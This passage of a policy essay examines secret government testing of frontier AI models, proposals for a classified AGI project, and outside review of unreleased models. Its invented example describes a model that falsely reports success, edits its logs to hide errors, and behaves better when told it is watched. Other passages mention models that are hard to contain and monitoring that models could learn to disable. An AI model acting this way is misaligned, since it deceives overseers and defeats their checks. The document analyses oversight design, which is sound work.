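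These are good reasons for hiding the tasks the NSA is currently using. They are much weaker reasons for hiding retired tasks once the software's makers have fixed the flaws. They hardly apply to the rules on who can submit a model, how the NSA turns results into a score, and how a company can challenge a decision.

Confidentiality also depends on practical arrangements that the public knows nothing about. If the NSA sends its tasks to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer's staff might read them in the logs. After a few rounds of testing, the largest companies could know much of a benchmark that remained secret from everyone else. The NSA could prevent this by running the models on its own computers, but then the companies would have to trust it with their most valuable property. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models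 in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

### What outsiders cannot check

Under the order, the NSA helps set the threshold, and its director decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch errors.

Scoring choices that seem minor can decide the outcome. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, and a model has a one-in-five chance of completing any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the model will complete about 20 tasks, far below the threshold. With four independent attempts it will complete about 59, and with ten about 89. Real attackers can often try many times, so ten attempts may be the more realistic test. An outside expert could raise this point without seeing the tasks, but only if the NSA published its scoring rules.

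Cyber tests have a great advantage over the KGB's attempt to predict a nuclear war, because the testers can see whether a model has broken into a practice system. It's harder to know what score makes a model dangerous in the real world, where defenders notice intrusions and networks differ from the ones in the test. The public currently couldn't tell if the threshold was so high that dangerous models went unreviewed, or so low that it delayed useful ones, including those that would have helped defenders.

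The NSA protects American systems, but it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting flaws in other people's software. A public model that could find those flaws might make Americans safer while ruining some of the agency's methods. The NSA could then have its own reason to hold the model back, and it could classify that reason too. There is no evidence that this has happened. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, contrasts the process with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

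Secrecy also affects companies unequally. The firms that edited the draft know what the framework requires, but a smaller developer may not know whether it should submit its next model, and may be unable to plan for a 30-day delay. The commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that even at the large firms, most employees don't have clearances. An engineer might learn that a model had crossed the threshold but not which ability caused it, and would then have trouble making the next version safer. The colonel at Oak Ridge who wanted Feynman to hand over safety rules without the physics would have created a similar problem.

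It is also unclear whether companies may still share models with foreign governments, a question raised in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). If they may not, the framework would exclude foreign testers who could have noticed a mistake by comparing the NSA's results with their own.

The second critique, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that officials keep the red-team tests classified but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. Computing power is a crude guide to hacking ability, and a developer could stay just below the limit. But because the public measure would only select models for testing, the government could set the limit low and use the secret tests to distinguish among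 those models more precisely. This would help smaller companies while barely weakening security, though it would not show whether the secret tests were any good.

### Cleared outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding assessors who have clearances but do not work for the NSA. The Pentagon would choose them from federally funded research centres, which are private nonprofit or university institutions that do long-term work for the government. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

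The proposal is practical because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies. They could start much sooner than the American Physical Society did when it reviewed missile defence lasers in the 1980s and needed almost a year just to assemble a panel with access to secret data.

They are less independent of the government, though the federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as an advantage. An assessor that relies on the Pentagon for most of its work may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, that its threshold is wrong. Lincoln Laboratory was a partner in the project that produced SKYNET. It also supplied two of the five scientists who reviewed TRW's missile defence software in 1998, and that team had no data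 of its own.

To avoid repeating this, the assessors would need to write some of their own tasks. They could also test the benchmark with models that the public has used for a year or more. The threshold might be too low if such a model scored high but criminals had achieved little with it, and would clearly be too high if criminals had done serious damage with a model that scored below it. Cleared assessors could use classified evidence about real attacks, which would be valuable for this check.

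The federation admits that an extra review takes time. If the assessors examined every model, they would either use up part of the NSA's 30 days or make the company wait longer. They could avoid most of this by reviewing the benchmark twice a year and checking only a few decisions. The proposal would also be stronger if the assessors' findings went to Congress unaltered, as the weapons laboratories' yearly letters do. Otherwise the NSA could classify a critical report and make no changes.

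### Auditing the developers

A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, provides for independent audits of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

Qualified auditors may be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. An auditor hired by the company it examines also risks losing that client if it is strict. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed public rules and can face lawsuits if they approve false accounts.

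Auditors could still follow a company for a year and find out whether managers listened to staff who reported a dangerous ability, or whether they gave the government an accurate account of a model. The NSA probably cannot do this in 30 days. But the auditors would be checking the companies, not the NSA. If a company's tests showed that a model was harmless and the NSA's showed that it was dangerous, an auditor without a clearance could examine only the company's evidence.

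## Proposals for a secret government project to build frontier AI

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA tests models that private companies have built. Some people want the US government to take charge of building the most capable models in a classified project. Builders and testers would then work for the same secret organization, as they did at Los Alamos.

The proposed projects would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

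### Who would test, and who could object

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in June 2024 in "The Project", a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought that careful evaluations and safety standards would be too slow. He expected leaders to have to decide from ambiguous test results whether to delay the next training run by three months, while receiving intelligence that China was racing ahead. He wanted a "sane chain of command" for such decisions, but gave little detail on who would check the results or how dissenting testers could be heard.

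*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. The report, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Many of them are anonymous, and the published version has long redactions, so outsiders can check little of the evidence.

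Harris and Harris give dissent much more attention. They want an official responsible for AI control, with technical expertise, some authority over development and direct access to the project's leaders. They would protect whistleblowers and require staff to report problems. The oversight team would talk to researchers "directly and constantly", because people on both sides had complained that some companies' policy teams filter what the government hears. But the control official would still report to the project's leaders, whose plans a warning might delay.

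*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution paper, says it is too early to decide whether governments should build AGI and proposes that the United States and its allies first set up a partnership to find out what hostile states could do with advanced AI, partly by building dangerous models and studying them. It says companies "should not grade their own homework", so governments need experts who can judge the companies' tests. These experts would describe the risks and leave elected governments to weigh them against the benefits. The paper favours keeping civilian institutes in the lead, whereas the Trump administration later put the NSA in charge of its cyber tests. The paper proposes no procedure for evaluators who disagree with their superiors.

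### Seven safety features

The most detailed plan for testing and dissent is Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. It takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but proposes seven features to make one safer:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. A member of staff who disagrees can take the matter to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command. A surrogate can present the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous.
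2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run through a designated colleague, who stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, decides whether to train a larger model or use a new one inside the project. The builders must convince the board that each step is safe.
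4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. Another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage and has no other job.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises. It is separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
6. **A verification project.** Researchers at a national laboratory develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI. This work needs less secrecy, so foreign scientists can take part.
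7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how far AI may speed up the project's own research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

The dissent panel is modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it must try to resolve disputes instead of just recording them. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that people have sometimes suffered retaliation for using such channels, and that it is unclear whether existing law would protect them. The plan also requires evidence of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce for models much more capable than today's, so following it would delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that delay, but a government that started the project to win a race might not.

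### No announced project

By early December 2026, no government had announced adopting any of these plans. The United States had chosen to buy models from competing companies and test some of them in secret. A fully hidden project on this scale is unlikely, because everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it to adversaries. A secret contract to use a company's existing data centres would be harder to notice.

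Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast could still come true. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected.

### Theft, competition and classified threats

Supporters of a secret project worry most about theft. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit in a file that anyone with unrestricted access could copy. A spy who copied it would have the model without paying to train it. Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, a judgment they base largely on interviews.

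AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what stronger protection would require. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, defined five levels of security. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable state spy agencies, which can combine hacking, recruited insiders, tampered hardware and physical attacks. A project at this level might need a guarded building, computers with no outside connection, and checks on every supplier. Companies would probably need government help to reach it.

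However, a developer can keep a model's weights safe without hiding everything else about it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. A tester can usually question a model without being able to copy it. Some test results would help a thief or a rival developer, but many would not, such as how often a model hides its mistakes.

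The second argument is that a government project could take its time, while companies that compete for customers are under pressure to release models quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let it lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. Aschenbrenner hoped that a project with a clear lead could use some of that time to work on safety. A government project would not face commercial pressure, but it would still be under pressure to complete its mission quickly. Harris and Harris want thorough tests of whether AI can be controlled, but they also want speed, because they believe the race with China has already begun.

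The third advantage is access to classified knowledge of threats, which is also a reason to have the NSA test models. Zelikow and colleagues want government testers to combine this knowledge with the most capable models. But the government can give cleared testers access to both without building the models itself, and the NSA may already be doing so.

### Objections

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, that country's rivals would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

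Katzke and Futerman think the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because even the winner could lose everything. In a trust dilemma, each country would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, ways to verify an agreement would be more useful than a head start, and a secret project would make both sides more suspicious.

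The argument depends on governments believing that losing control is a serious danger. A leader who thinks AI is easy to control would still see a reason to race. Verifying an agreement is also difficult. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that chips able to enforce an agreement were years away. The two sides agree more than this suggests, because the Gladstone report also recommends that the government develop such chips and be able to stop if control looks too hard.

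Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, raised a different objection in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025). Developers use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them. If they use these systems for AI research, a flawed model could pass its faults on to its successors, and progress could speed up without the public or other institutions noticing. A small group could also gain enormous power this way. The report is mainly about companies, but its argument applies at least as strongly to a classified project, where it would be a crime for staff to tell outsiders.

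Merging the laboratories would also remove the rivals best able to check one another's work, as Los Alamos checked Livermore's X-ray laser. Recruiting replacements would be hard. Background checks can take years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers. Other researchers would refuse to live at a remote site. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed doubted the government could run such a project from day to day. Aschenbrenner himself was "not confident" that it would be competent, though he thought start-ups would be worse.

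### A hypothetical warning under two designs

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A secret project uses a model to write and run its experiments. A tester gives the model 200 programming tasks that are impossible to complete, so it should always report failure. In 30 cases, it instead reports success and alters its log to hide the error. When the tester repeats the tasks and tells the model that someone is watching, it does this in only four cases.

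In the first design, the project has a single chain of command:

1. The tester tells the team leader, who takes the problem seriously and informs the head of safety.
2. The developers retrain the model on the 30 failures. When they run the same 200 tasks again, it hides only two errors.
3. The head of safety tells the director that testers found a problem with honesty and reduced it by more than 90 percent.
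4. The director has just heard that a rival country is three months behind, and approves the model for more work.

Nobody has lied, but the model may have learned to recognize these tasks without becoming more honest. The tester suspects this, but does not know that a team in another compartment uses the model's logs to decide whether the next model is safe. That team has never heard of the 30 failures. The tester could go to an inspector general, who might see only a difference of opinion about a repair that every manager had approved. The tester may also remember that the FBI searched the homes of the people who complained about Trailblazer.

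In the second design, another cleared team works for a separate agency. It has its own access to the model, can see into every compartment, and must send its findings unaltered to the congressional intelligence committees:

1. The tester's report goes to the second team as well as to the team leader.
2. After the retraining, the second team writes 200 new impossible tasks. The model hides 26 errors.
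3. The second team discovers who relies on the logs and warns them.
4. The director and the committees receive its report on the same day. The director can add a reply but cannot change the report.
5. The director must now restrict the model or explain to legislators why that is unnecessary. They can hold a closed hearing or withhold money, but they cannot tell the public.

If a warning in the first design has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of its three handovers with its meaning intact, it has about a 51 percent chance of reaching the director intact. If the second team has a 60 percent chance of confirming the fault, and its report then has a 90 percent chance of reaching legislators intact, the chance that at least one warning gets through rises to about 78 percent, provided the two routes fail independently. If the second team had reused the original tasks, it would have found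 the same two errors and added almost nothing.

The second design has drawbacks. More people would have access to the secrets, and legislators might not understand the report or might leak it. If six false alarms a year each stopped work for a week, the project would lose more than a tenth of its time. A single chain of command could also work well under a director who asked for new tasks, and that director could stop the model at once without persuading anyone else.

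The plan in Hastings-Woodhouse lies between the two designs. It has separate risk and audit teams and a board that could refuse permission, but Congress would hear about problems mainly through an inspector general's reports. Requiring that the risk team's findings be sent to Congress unaltered would bring the plan close to the second design.

### Unreleased models at private companies

Private companies already hold powerful models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of 15 July. An internal model called Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's other leading model. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low.

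METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that it was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

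The reviewers had read a private version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had a reasonable motive to withhold some details, such as easy ways to disable the monitoring, because future models could learn them from their training data.

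Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither and that they did not change their conclusions. The right of veto still matters, because the public would probably never hear of a review that a company had blocked. METR's reviewers also worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic then gave METR more access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This arrangement resembles the second cleared team in the example, except that the company grants the access and no report to legislators is required.

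The first results showed the arrangement's limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Both organizations had seen that evidence and were still very uncertain what it meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

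METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and describe much of it in general terms. Readers of a classified evaluation may not know that such evidence exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

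*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The article does not establish how widely staff share these fears, but the people who raised them work close to models that outsiders cannot examine.

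OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the company would lose the users who discover many of a model's faults. It might also never submit the model to the NSA, because the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 is designed for models that will be released.
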